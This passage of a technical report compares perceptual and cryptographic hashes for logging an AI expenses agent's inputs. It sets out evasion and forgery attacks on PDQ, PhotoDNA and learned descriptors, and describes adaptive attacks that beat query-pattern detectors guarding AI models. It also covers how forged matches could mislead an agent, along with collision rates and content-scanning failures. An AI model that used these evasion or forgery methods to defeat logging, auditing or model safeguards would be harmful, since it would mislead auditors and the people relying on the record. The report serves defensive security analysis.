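| Winner of the 2021 copy-detection contest | 100% | 100% at 8 levels |
| SSCD | 100% | 97% at 8 levels |
| DINOv2, small version | 100% | 36% at 8 levels |
| CLIP | 100% | 5% at 8 levels |
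| ISCC image code | 81% | 4% at 16 levels |
| PDQ | 22% | 6% at 16 levels |

No learned descriptor withstood evasion. PDQ did better at 2 levels, but the attack evaded it for 56% of images at 4 levels and 97% at 8. So a firm that uses PDQ can't assume that an altered receipt will look suspicious.

The methods differed much more in how easily they could be forged. SSCD and the contest winner were the best at recognising edited copies in the same benchmark, but they were also the easiest to forge. Changes of at most 4 levels were enough to forge 60% of matches for SSCD and 87% for the contest winner. The researchers think both results arise because the similarity between two descriptors changes smoothly as the pixels change. This helps the network recognise a slightly altered copy, and it also helps a forger alter one picture until it matches another. A firm that chose its fingerprint only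 for its tolerance of phone-app edits and screenshots would therefore get one of the easiest to forge.

Forgery remained rare for PDQ and the ISCC code even when the attacker could change pixels by up to 16 levels. Changes of that size can be visible, especially on a plain background such as the white paper of a receipt.

As described earlier, Kazempourradi and colleagues altered pictures to mislead DINOv2, SSCD and CLIP, and PDQ still matched every one. In this black-box test of other methods that the attack hadn't used, the contest winner missed only 10% of the pictures, while the ISCC code missed about half, which the researchers again blame on its trimming of plain borders. The attack was aimed at SSCD and DINOv2, so their failure is little evidence of how they would fare against someone who didn't have the networks.

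The researchers repeated the evasion tests on 30 video clips. White-box attacks at 4 levels evaded the learned video descriptors for every clip, while the hashes, including TMK+PDQF, still matched all of them. But trimming a little from the edges of the frame broke the match for the typical clip under each of these hashes. A slight shift in pitch or tempo also broke the typical match for Chromaprint and the other audio methods that identify a particular recording. An employee who wants to hide that two claims rest on the same recorded call therefore doesn't need to know how the fingerprint works.

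### The case that these hashes are robust

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that earlier studies had ignored the limits a real attacker faces, and that a black-box attack with no limits may always succeed. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 photographs with three restrictions:

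- The attacker could compute only about 5,000 hashes per picture.
- The distortion had to stay below 0.1, on a scale where 1 would mean turning a completely black picture white.
- Evasion had to change at least 30% of the hash's bits, and a forged match had to come within 10% of the target's.

Under these conditions, no attack forged a match for any of the three hashes. Evasion succeeded for at most 1% of pictures with PDQ and 28% with NeuralHash, but for 92% with PhotoDNA. The PhotoDNA result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all three hashes are notably robust.

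Comparing results for a single hash helps show which restriction matters most. Madden and colleagues list their PDQ results alongside those of the earlier studies, all at a threshold of 30% of the bits.

| Study | Goal | Hashes computed per picture | Distortion | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | Evasion | Up to 8 million | 0.1 | 73% |
| Madden and colleagues | Evasion | About 5,000 | Below 0.1 | 1% |
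| Prokos and colleagues | Forged match | About 600,000 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | Forged match | About 5,000 | Below 0.1 | 0% |

The two evasion studies in the table allowed similar distortion and used the same threshold, so the number of attempts probably accounts for most of the difference in their results. The 2026 benchmark supports this reading. Its white-box attackers evaded PDQ for 97% of images with changes of at most 8 levels, or only about 0.03 on the same distortion scale.

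For forged matches, distortion seems to matter more. The images Prokos and colleagues forged had changed about four times as much as Madden and colleagues allow. Zhang and colleagues' PDQ forgeries were about as distorted, so they would probably exceed the limit too. In the benchmark, the attacker knew PDQ completely but could make only modest changes, averaging about 0.04 on this scale, and the forgery rate was 6%. The studies are therefore fairly consistent in showing that a well-informed attacker can evade PDQ with changes people would barely notice, but that forging a match between two unrelated pictures usually leaves visible damage.

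The evasion rate also depends on the threshold. PDQ's usual threshold is about 12% of the bits. Madden and colleagues' best attack evaded PDQ for 64% of pictures when they required a change of 10% of the bits, and for 10% of pictures when they required 20%. The rate at the usual threshold must therefore lie between 10% and 64%, well above the 1% they emphasise.

The 10% threshold that Madden and colleagues used was too strict for PhotoDNA to be useful in practice. In a separate test of ordinary edits, resizing changed at least 10% of the PhotoDNA bits for 99% of 1,000 pictures. Since the threshold rejects almost every resized copy of the right picture, its rejection of forgeries is little evidence that PhotoDNA resists them. The high rejection rate may be partly due to how they counted differences. They compared PhotoDNA's 144 numbers bit by bit, and when a number rises from 127 to 128, all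 eight of its bits change even though the difference is tiny. However, relaxing the threshold to 30% didn't produce any forged matches either.

Their limit of 5,000 hashes is reasonable for an attacker who must send every attempt to a server that someone else controls. They defend the black-box assumption by saying that companies keep the implementations secret, but anyone can download PDQ and run it without limit. They also mention that slow software restricted how many queries they could process, so the limit partly reflects their own setup.

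Madden and colleagues suggest that the robustness they found comes from the way a tiny change to a picture can flip several bits of its hash unpredictably, which makes it hard for a black-box attacker to work out which changes help. They propose adding randomness to the hash to strengthen this effect. But their experiments didn't include a white-box attacker, who can sometimes avoid the problem by studying the hash function itself.

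An evader may not need any of these techniques. In the same test of ordinary edits, rotating a picture changed at least 30% of the fingerprint's bits for all 1,000 pictures with PhotoDNA and PDQ, and for 96% of them with NeuralHash. A rotated receipt is easy to notice, but a crooked photograph doesn't prove that its owner was trying to deceive anyone.

### Detectors that remember past queries

Some attackers have to send thousands of nearly identical pictures to someone else's server, and several research groups have tried to protect AI models by detecting this pattern. Their detectors store a fingerprint of every picture a user submits and raise an alarm when too many are alike. Used this way, fingerprints are evidence of a pattern in what the AI system saw that no single log entry would reveal.

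In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago published one such detector, Blacklight, and reported that it caught nearly all the attacks they tried, usually after only a few queries. A year later, Ryan Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight and similar detectors against attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it. In some of their tests, the attackers' success rate rose from close to zero to almost 100%.

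The first evaluations mostly used attackers who behaved as if no detector existed. Most tests of perceptual hashes on ordinary edits have the same weakness. These detectors also need a threshold for deciding when two queries are similar, and an attacker can try to keep his queries just different enough to avoid being flagged. For the expenses agent, such a detector would catch an employee who experimented through the upload page, but not one who experimented on his laptop and uploaded only the finished picture.

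### How an evaded match affects the receipt

If the firm uses PDQ to reject receipts it has already paid, an employee can no longer get paid twice by re-saving the photograph. But an employee who can run PDQ himself could make a copy whose hash falls outside the threshold, even though it looks the same to a person and almost certainly reads the same to the model. The log would then contain two apparently unrelated fingerprints for one dinner, and an auditor searching for matches to the first wouldn't find the second.

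If the firm evades a match by hashing a deliberately altered copy on arrival, the mismatch is more misleading with PDQ than with SHA-256. People expect small changes to break an exact hash match, so they would look for an innocent cause. But if PDQ fails to match two pictures that look identical, a reader might take that as proof that the client's copy is false.

Evasion is hard to prove afterwards. An expert who has both the original picture and the suspected copy can compare them pixel by pixel and may find small changes that ordinary compression wouldn't produce. But if only the fingerprints were kept, nobody can tell a deliberately altered receipt from a different receipt.

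### What a forged match does to the record

A forged match connects a log entry to content that the agent never saw. If the firm logs SSCD descriptors, an employee who has read the entry could change a photograph of a hotel bill almost imperceptibly so that it matches, then present it as the document he uploaded. With PDQ, this would succeed much less often and would probably leave marks that a careful reader could see.

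However, these studies tested whether unrelated pictures could be made to match. Two receipts that differ in one digit probably match without any forgery, so the low forgery rates for PDQ and the ISCC code offer no reassurance in a dispute about a small detail. These rates are more useful for deciding whether the agent received a restaurant receipt or something else.

Forged matches can also mislead an agent while it is working. C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media come from, attaches a signed record of origin to a file. If the record is lost when someone copies the file, software can use a perceptual fingerprint to find it again. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that an attacker could make an unrelated picture match a registered photograph, so that the software returns the photograph's record for that picture. An agent that used this lookup to check a receipt might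 then conclude that a fake came from a restaurant's own billing system.

### Disowning a true record

The possibility of forgery helps someone who wants to deny a true record. Suppose the firm finds the 480-dollar photograph in an old backup, and its perceptual hash matches the log. The employee can claim that somebody at the firm altered another picture until it matched. He can cite published research to support this without carrying out an attack or even understanding one. Fake videos similarly make it easier for people to dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend".

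An auditor should judge the claim by what the forger would have had to do. If the photograph is sharp and its PDQ hash is only a few bits from the logged one, a forgery from an unrelated picture is unlikely, since none of the studies here reports a forged PDQ match that close. The same claim about an SSCD descriptor should be taken more seriously, because attacks in the benchmark routinely produced such forgeries with small changes. But if the employee says someone added a zero to his genuine 48-dollar receipt, a match under any of these methods is almost no evidence against him.

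An SHA-256 match is much harder to dispute, because nobody can make a second file with the same hash. Anyone denying the match would have to argue that someone changed the log. An investigator can test that claim by checking who had access to the log and when, using timestamps and signatures.

Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend using a perceptual match only to find a candidate record, which someone must then confirm, and never as evidence that content is authentic. C2PA's rules make the same distinction. They allow software to use a perceptual fingerprint or watermark, called a soft binding, to find a record, but not to replace the hard binding, a cryptographic link to the exact file.

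## Accidental matches and the effect of scale

A picture can also match a log entry by accident, even when nobody has altered either one. This is very unlikely in a single comparison, but an investigator who searches a firm's whole archive for a receipt makes millions of comparisons, which makes an accidental match more likely. The best-known estimates of how often such comparisons produce false matches come from the people who built or ran the systems.

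### NeuralHash on 202,599 faces

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (USENIX Security 2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for accidental matches among ordinary photographs. They used 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces from the public CelebA dataset, four blurred versions of that set, and another set of the same size with no people in it. They computed the NeuralHash value of every picture, searched each set for equal values, and inspected the pictures that matched. They counted a match as accidental only if the two pictures were clearly different, so unclear cases did not count against the hash.

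NeuralHash produces 96 bits, so ideally the first accidental match would appear after about 2^48 pictures, or 280 trillion. Among the sharp faces, it appeared after about 2^16, or 65,000.

| Image set | Accidental matches | Pictures hashed before the first | Near-identical pictures missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No people | 0 | None found | Not reported |
| Sharp faces | 12 | 70,000 | 65% |
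| Light blur | 12 | 38,000 | 66% |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | 70,000 | 77% |
| Medium blur | 126 | 6,200 | 58% |
| Heavy blur | 270 | 3,100 | 47% |

The last column concerns the 4,629 or more pictures in CelebA that duplicate or closely resemble another one. NeuralHash gave most of them a different value from their twin. (The paper's own counts imply slightly higher rates than it prints, for example 66% for sharp faces.)

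Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel included blurred faces because people who share abuse images may blur a face to hide the person's identity. An out-of-focus photograph of a receipt loses detail in a similar way, but the study didn't include documents.

### Why the faces matched so soon

A 96-bit hash separates pictures well only if each bit is 1 about half the time and the bits vary independently. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked both conditions on 30,000 pictures from each set. In the set without people, every bit was 1 for between 35% and 65% of the pictures. 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range for sharp faces, and 61 did for heavily blurred faces.

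Suppose bit *i* is 1 with probability *p*ᵢ. Two pictures agree on that bit if both have a 1 or both have a 0, which happens with probability *p*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)². If the bits are independent, the probability that two pictures agree on all *n* bits is the product

*P* = [*p*₁² + (1 − *p*₁)²] × [*p*₂² + (1 − *p*₂)²] × … × [*p*ₙ² + (1 − *p*ₙ)²].

In a toy hash of four independent, fair bits, two pictures have a 0.5 chance of agreeing on each bit, so *P*, the chance that they agree on all four, is 1 in 16. If each bit is 1 for 80% of pictures, the chance of agreeing on each bit rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and *P* rises to 0.21, or about 1 in 5. If the third and fourth bits also always copy the first two, any two pictures that agree on the first two bits agree on all four, and *P* rises to 0.68², or 0.46, which is almost half.

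With the measured values for sharp faces, the formula predicts a first match after about 2^43.5 pictures. Bias alone therefore explains only a small part of the drop from 2^48 to 2^16, and dependence between the bits must account for the rest. Pairs of bits showed clear signs of this dependence. Two independent, fair bits should be equal in about half of all pictures. The share of pairs that were equal in fewer than 40% or more than 60% of pictures was 0.2% in the set without people, 14% for sharp faces and 48% for heavily blurred faces.

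Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expressed the combined effect as the length of an ideal hash that would produce as many accidental matches. That length is about 31 bits for sharp faces and 26 bits for heavily blurred ones. The pair rate, the probability that two different pictures match, is therefore about 1 in 1.7 billion for sharp faces and 1 in 67 million for heavily blurred ones.

Portraits have a similar layout, with a face in the middle and background around it. Receipts also resemble other receipts, and web forms other web forms, so their hashes may likewise use far fewer bits than they contain.

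### PhotoDNA at two thresholds

PhotoDNA's 144 numbers take up 1,152 bits, and recompressing an image usually changes at least one of them, so the software has to accept nearby values. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the leaked program on the sharp faces with thresholds of 150 and 175, the range Steinebach had recommended.

| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental matches | 1 | 32 |
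| Pictures hashed before the first | 131,000 | 25,000 |
| Pair rate | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 600 million |
| Near-identical pictures missed | 24% | 18% |

Raising the threshold by 25 recovered a quarter of the missed pictures but multiplied the accidental matches by 32. The accidental match rate at a threshold of 150 is based on a single match, so the true value could easily be several times higher or lower.

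Steinebach had seen no accidental matches at these thresholds. The lowest distance at which one appeared in his cheerleader photographs was between 200 and 225, while Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one at 144. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the face test made far more comparisons. Steinebach's 2,000 cheerleader photographs form about 2 million pairs, and his larger test made 96 million comparisons between 600 randomly chosen pictures and a collection of 160,000. The faces form about 20 billion pairs. At a rate of one accidental match per 600 million pairs, Steinebach would most likely have found none at these thresholds. He warned that his tests were minimal compared with practical use, where systems might check billions of pictures a day against larger lists, and that users might need a lower threshold.

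The figures for missed pictures also measure different things. Steinebach's nearly perfect results were for compressed and resized copies of the same photograph. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also expected matches for pictures with a different colour filter and for separate shots of someone in almost the same pose. In a dispute over a log entry, a separate shot is a different photograph, so some of the misses they counted would be correct results.

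### Limits of the face tests

The NeuralHash test counted only exact matches. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Apple's published documents indicate that its system would also have accepted near matches. That would catch some of the missed pictures but add accidental matches, so the study probably overstates the rate of misses and understates the rate of accidental matches.

CelebA also consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, and more than 70% of the pictures show white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel expect real abuse images to be more varied, with error rates that may be somewhat lower. They asked organisations that hold such images to take part in a test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

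Finding no accidental matches among 20 billion pairs in the set without people makes a rate above about 1 in 7 billion pairs unlikely, but it doesn't prove that other pictures can't match by accident.

Apple and Microsoft both saw the results before publication. According to the researchers, Apple reproduced all of them, acknowledged the problems and was investigating solutions. The researchers were in "constructive discussions" with Microsoft and say their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. Apple had already replaced the NeuralHash model on its Macs around the end of 2023 without explaining why. The new model again produced 12 accidental matches among the sharp faces, but more than 500 with medium blur and more than 1,000 with heavy blur.

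### An earlier search in ImageNet

Brad Dwyer, a founder of the computer-vision company Roboflow, used NeuralHash to hash the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public research collection. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reported two exact natural collisions, meaning accidental matches between unmodified pictures. A picture of a nail had the same hash as one of a ski, and a picture of a hatchet had the same hash as one of a nematode worm. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrongly describe their paper as the first work to demonstrate such collisions in NeuralHash. An early version of it (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2024) appeared in November 2024, more than three years after Roboflow's report.

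Dwyer also found 8,272 exact duplicate files and 595 other matches. Apart from the two accidents, nearly all of the 595 were correct, because the pictures differed only in size, compression, a watermark or a similar detail.

Dwyer gave the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but that total counts every pair twice. There are about 1 trillion distinct pairs, so the rate is 1 in 500 billion, roughly 300 times lower than for the sharp faces. The newer study's main contribution is showing how much worse the same hash performs on one common kind of picture. Dwyer's search does not affect the study's separate claim to be the first to report PhotoDNA matches at such low thresholds.

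### The "1 in 50 billion" and "one in a trillion" figures

In 2023 the European Commission reported that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this figure to *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), written testimony to a US House committee by Farid, the computer scientist who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. They say Farid doesn't explain in the testimony how he arrived at the figure.

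The number is older than PhotoDNA. In 2008 Microsoft, Farid and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such images in the United States, listed it among four requirements for any detection technology. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people later quoted a target as if it were a measurement. In an interview for SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), Farid agreed that the requirements had been "set up to fail" and said that no technology could yet meet any of them. He also thought the early discussions had addressed the wrong problem.

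Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the real false-match rate is many orders of magnitude higher than 1 in 50 billion. Whether that is fair depends on what the 1 in 50 billion figure counts. Their rates give the share of pictures in a collection that match at least one other picture, and the highest are extrapolations to 100 million pictures. PhotoDNA's rate per pair of pictures, at a threshold of 150, is 1 in 20 billion, which is quite close to the requirement. But the requirement is about misclassifying an image, and a scanner compares each image with a whole list. With a list of a million fingerprints, the same per-pair rate would produce a false match for about 1 image in 20,000.

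Steinebach mentions an even lower figure, attributed to NCMEC, of less than 1 in 1 trillion for PhotoDNA. He suspects that it mixes test results with mathematical assumptions.

Apple's "one in a trillion" is an upper limit on the chance of wrongly flagging an account, rather than a single image. Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate, 1 in a million, and planned to flag an account only after about 30 matches. Apple described this safety margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

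Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple assumed a photo library larger than any real one and calculated how many matches to require. The post leaves readers to work out the size of that library, which is just under 6 million photographs. If matches are independent, such a library would produce five or six false matches on average, and 30 about once in a trillion times. They may not be independent, because people often take several shots of one scene. Many of the closest pairs in Steinebach's larger collection came from such series, so when one photograph matches by accident, other shots in its series may also match. The post considers Apple's method reasonable if nobody is trying to cause matches, but says it fails if someone is.

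Apple's test is also hard to compare with the others. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, a critique by Sarah Jamie Lewis, points out that Apple did not disclose the size of the list or what kinds of photographs made up most of the test. If the list held 20,000 fingerprints, three false matches would mean about one per 670 billion pairs, similar to Dwyer's result. If it held a million, the rate would be about one per 33 trillion. Lewis also considers 100 million photographs a small sample, since WhatsApp users were already sending 4.5 billion a day in 2017.

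| Estimate | Rate | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farid's figure for PhotoDNA | 1 in 50 billion | Unclear |
| Apple's test of NeuralHash | 3 in 100 million | One photograph against a list of unknown size |
| Apple's design target | 1 in 1 trillion | One account reaching about 30 matches |
| Roboflow, NeuralHash on ImageNet | 1 in 500 billion | One pair of pictures |
| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, NeuralHash on sharp faces | 1 in 1.7 billion | One pair of pictures |
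| Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, PhotoDNA on sharp faces at 150 | 1 in 20 billion | One pair of pictures |

A dispute over a receipt usually concerns a single match, so Apple's account-level figure has no bearing on it.

### From one comparison to a whole archive

Suppose an archive holds *N* fingerprints and the pair rate is *p*. Searching it for one picture takes *N* comparisons and returns *Np* accidental matches on average. With ten million fingerprints and a pair rate of 10^-7, each search returns an average of one accidental match.

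If searches return an average of one accidental match and the comparisons are independent, about 63% of searches return at least one. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the chance of at least one accidental match can't exceed *Np*, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

How much this matters depends on what someone does with the archive. The following figures are for ten million records and a pair rate of 10^-7.

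| Task | Comparisons | Accidental matches expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare a photograph with one known entry | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Search the archive for a photograph | 10 million | 1 |
| Compare every record with every other | 50 trillion | 5 million |

In the dispute over 48 or 480 dollars, the date and the employee's account already identify the entry. An unrelated picture would almost certainly not match it, so if the client's photograph matches, chance is a poor explanation. The same match would be much weaker evidence if an investigator had found the entry by searching ten million records for anything similar.

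A firm that checks each new receipt against all the receipts it has already paid runs a search each time. If pairs of receipts matched by accident as often as pairs of faces do under PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175, a firm with a million stored receipts would wrongly flag about 1 honest claim in 600.

Very low pair rates are also difficult to verify. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a pair rate of 10^-9 would limit accidental matches to 1% of searches in an archive of ten million, but their benchmark could not measure rates below 10^-8. The 64-bit versions of pHash and the ISCC code couldn't reach even that level. Even with a threshold of zero, which accepts only identical codes, too many different pictures matched.

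Cryptographic hashes don't have this problem. Among ten million different files, the chance that any two share a SHA-256 hash by accident is less than 1 in 10^63.

### Archives of nearly identical pages

The *Np* rule uses an average pair rate, but an archive of agent screenshots probably contains many pairs that are far more alike than average. For example, an expenses agent may open the same approval page thousands of times, with only the name, date and amount changing.

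Kazempourradi and colleagues had a similar problem with their product photographs. Sellers put the same artwork on cases for different phones, or photograph the same ring with another stone. For their main results, they removed such near-copies, including 6,015 of the 100,000 extra pictures in the registry and 486 of the 2,000 products used to test for false matches. They then repeated the evaluation with the near-copies left in, counting each as a different item. To keep false matches to 1% of searches, they had to make the thresholds much stricter, and the methods then missed most of the altered copies.

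| Method | Copies found, near-copies removed | Copies found, near-copies left in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSCD | 73% | 24% |
| DINOv2, small version | 63% | 19% |
| PDQ | 50% | 21% |
| pHash, 256 bits | 49% | 0% |

Almost no difference remained between the methods, except that pHash no longer had a usable threshold. The researchers conclude that grouping near-copies of a design under one entry improves accuracy more than choosing a better fingerprint does.

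A second check compares small details in the picture with those in the stored original. With DINOv2, a moderate setting of this check reduced false matches from 180 to 104 in 26,820 searches and hardly affected the number of copies found. On the data used to set the check, removing every false match required such a strict setting that the share of copies found fell from 61% to 21%. Two phone cases with the same artwork share most of their details, so the check correctly confirms that the pictures have common content, but it can't show that they are pictures of the same item.

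None of these tests used agent screenshots, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Agents that save 30,000 screenshots a day would fill an archive of ten million in about 11 months. Suppose 50,000 of those screenshots show the approval page, each for a different claim, and each one's fingerprint matches 99% of the others. A search for one page would then return about 49,500 wrong entries. At a pair rate of 10^-7, unrelated pictures would add only about one more, so lowering that rate would make almost no difference.

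Limiting the search to one employee or one run of the agent reduces *N*, but it may keep the records that are easiest to confuse with each other. An agent that fills in a form step by step can save ten screenshots of it within a minute, and they may differ by only a few characters.

For such an archive, the firm could follow the benchmark's advice and group the screenshots by page. A perceptual match would then indicate which page the agent had open, and the time and sequence number in the log would distinguish one visit from another. The SHA-256 hash can usually distinguish visits too. But if an agent downloads exactly the same file twice, both entries contain the same hash, and no one can tell from a copy of the file which download it came from.

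## What deployed content scanning has shown

Technology companies compare fingerprints on a large scale to find known images of child sexual abuse among the pictures people upload. Microsoft's PhotoDNA has been used this way for more than 15 years. The public record of these systems includes some serious mistakes, but only some of them involved the fingerprint. When a scanner flags a harmless picture, the fault can lie in four places.

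| Where the fault lies | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hash function | Two different pictures match, or two copies of one picture don't | The NeuralHash collisions of 2021 |
| The list | The match is correct, but someone put a harmless picture on the list | A cartoon about the Colombian police |
| The human review | A person looks at the picture and makes the wrong decision | Failed appeals over the same cartoon |
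| A detector that uses no hashes | Software wrongly judges a new picture or message to be illegal | A father's photographs for a doctor |

### Apple's plan to scan photographs on the phone

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that American users' iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud storage. Google, Facebook and Microsoft already compared pictures with such lists, according to DW's *Apple's new anti-child sex abuse imagery tech* (2021), but companies usually did this on their own servers. Apple chose client-side scanning, on the phone itself, so that it would learn nothing about pictures that didn't match.

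Apple described the process in a security review that month. The phone would compute each photograph's NeuralHash value and compare it with an encrypted list stored in the operating system. The phone couldn't determine whether the photograph matched. It would upload the encrypted result with a small version of the picture, and Apple's servers could open the results for matching pictures only after an account had passed the threshold of about 30 matches. The server would then check the small pictures against the list using a different perceptual hash. If they still matched, an Apple employee would look at them and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

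Apple also planned safeguards in case an error or government pressure put fingerprints of pictures that weren't abuse images on the list. It had no legal access to the abuse images, so it couldn't check what the child-safety organisations had fingerprinted. It would use only fingerprints that at least two organisations in different jurisdictions had submitted independently. It also promised to publish a cryptographic hash of the finished list, so that users could confirm their phones held the same list as everyone else's, though they couldn't check what was on it.

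The reviewers wouldn't have had the listed image either. Apple asked them only to judge whether the flagged picture showed abuse. A careful reviewer would therefore have rejected a harmless picture whether it had matched by accident, through forgery or because of a bad list entry.

Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, soon became public. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it in iOS 14.3, an iPhone operating system released eight months earlier, and rebuilt it to run on an ordinary computer. On 18 August, the security expert Schneier (2021) reported the first collision in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*. Early tests also suggested that NeuralHash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made several pictures that matched chosen targets, according to *Bugs in our Pockets*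 (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of client-side scanning by 14 security researchers including Schneier.

Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, as MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported, and pointed to the private second check on its servers and to the human review. This was a reasonable answer to the fear of false accusations. To get someone reported, an attacker would have had to place about 30 forged pictures in that person's account, get them past the second hash function, which the attacker couldn't inspect, and persuade a human reviewer that they showed abuse. But the hash function on the phone was no longer secret, so anyone who wanted to evade the scan could test altered pictures at home.

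Apple postponed the launch of its CSAM scanning system in September 2021 and, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), dropped the plan in December 2022. The Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, later asked what Apple was doing about abuse images. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied in August 2023 that Apple had found no practical way to build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023), he said that scanning could give attackers new openings, lead to wider surveillance and sweep up innocent people. Apple's published reasons were mostly about how others might exploit or extend the system, and much less about how often NeuralHash made mistakes.

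Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, although Apple dropped the plan, and that Apple has not disclosed what it does there. They extracted the copy they tested from iPhone software 16.2, which Apple released in the same month that it dropped the plan. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) lists NeuralHash among the tools in use for detecting known abuse images, although Apple had withdrawn the only such use it ever announced.

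### A correct match with a wrong list entry

Apple never deployed its system, so it produced no record of real mistakes. Meta has run its matching system for years, and one of the system's mistakes is unusually well documented because it reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the post, which had only three views. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a "bank", a list of fingerprints with an action attached, for images linked to criminal organisations. The software then found and removed copies of the cartoon across the platform.

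The hash function made no error here, because the removed pictures were copies of the picture in the bank. SHA-256 would have found every identical file just as reliably.

People made the mistakes, at more than one stage. Meta's rules required two reviewers to agree before an image went into this bank. Of the 215 users who appealed the removals, 210 won. The other five lost, although Meta later decided that all the removals had been wrong. In the case that reached the Board, the reviewer upheld the removal but cited a different rule, the one against incitement to violence. Nobody took the cartoon out of the bank, so the software could keep removing copies while reviewers were restoring them.

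The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta had still not acted on the alert when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta also refused to let the Board publish the total number of removals, saying it would give an inaccurate picture of the system's quality. The Board was particularly concerned that Meta didn't measure how accurate its banks were for each of its content rules.

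Outsiders could not have found the error in the bank. In a comment on the case, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) noted that Meta published little about the bank and that it was unclear whether the bank included fingerprints from an industry list of terrorist content. Meta's response to the Board, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes new procedures for sending such images back for review and an early test of a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find patterns behind false removals.

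### An accusation without a hash match

The best-known false accusation from a scanning system arose without a match to any list of known images. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google flagged the photographs, closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, as Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in 2022.

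He had only just taken the photographs, so no list could have contained them. A classifier, which is a neural network trained to recognise new abuse images, flagged them by estimating what they showed instead of comparing them with known images. A human reviewer agreed with the classifier. The case is good evidence that classifiers and reviewers can both misjudge a family photograph, but it does not show how often perceptual hashes match the wrong picture.

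### What the official error rates measure

The European Commission asks providers that scan messages in the EU to report their errors each year. Five did so for 2023 and 2024, but they counted different things.

| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the rate counts | Hash matching alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm | Yes |
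| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of items acted on | Not stated |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action | No, only new images and grooming |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Reversed account restrictions, as a share of appeals | Not stated |
| Microsoft | None | None | Microsoft said it had too little data | Not applicable |

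Only Google's figures clearly concern hash matching. Reviewers judged that about 1 in 183 of the items Google's software flagged in 2024 were not abuse images. This rate may include both items whose hash matched the wrong picture and items correctly matched to a listed picture that wasn't illegal.

In the same report, the European Commission repeats the claim that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion. Google's rate doesn't directly contradict this, because it is a share of pictures flagged, while the PhotoDNA figure is apparently a share of all pictures scanned. But if Google's hash matching were that accurate, its ten false matches in 2024 would imply that it had scanned about 500 billion items, or more than 1,000 for every person in the EU. Google didn't report how many items it scanned or which hash functions produced the errors.

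Microsoft's figures show why the difference between these two kinds of rate matters. In 2024 it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 1 in 370,000. At that volume, a hash function that wrongly matched one harmless item in a million would produce 9,600 false matches, and more than a quarter of the items it flagged would be harmless.

Meta's rate depends on who appeals. In 2024, users appealed Meta's action on about 76,900 items and won in 2.3% of those cases. Meta counts every removal without an appeal as correct. By this method, it would have counted 210 errors for the Colombian cartoon and missed all the wrongful removals that nobody contested. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say the 0.12% is in line with their estimates for PhotoDNA, but those estimates cover accidental matches within a collection, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

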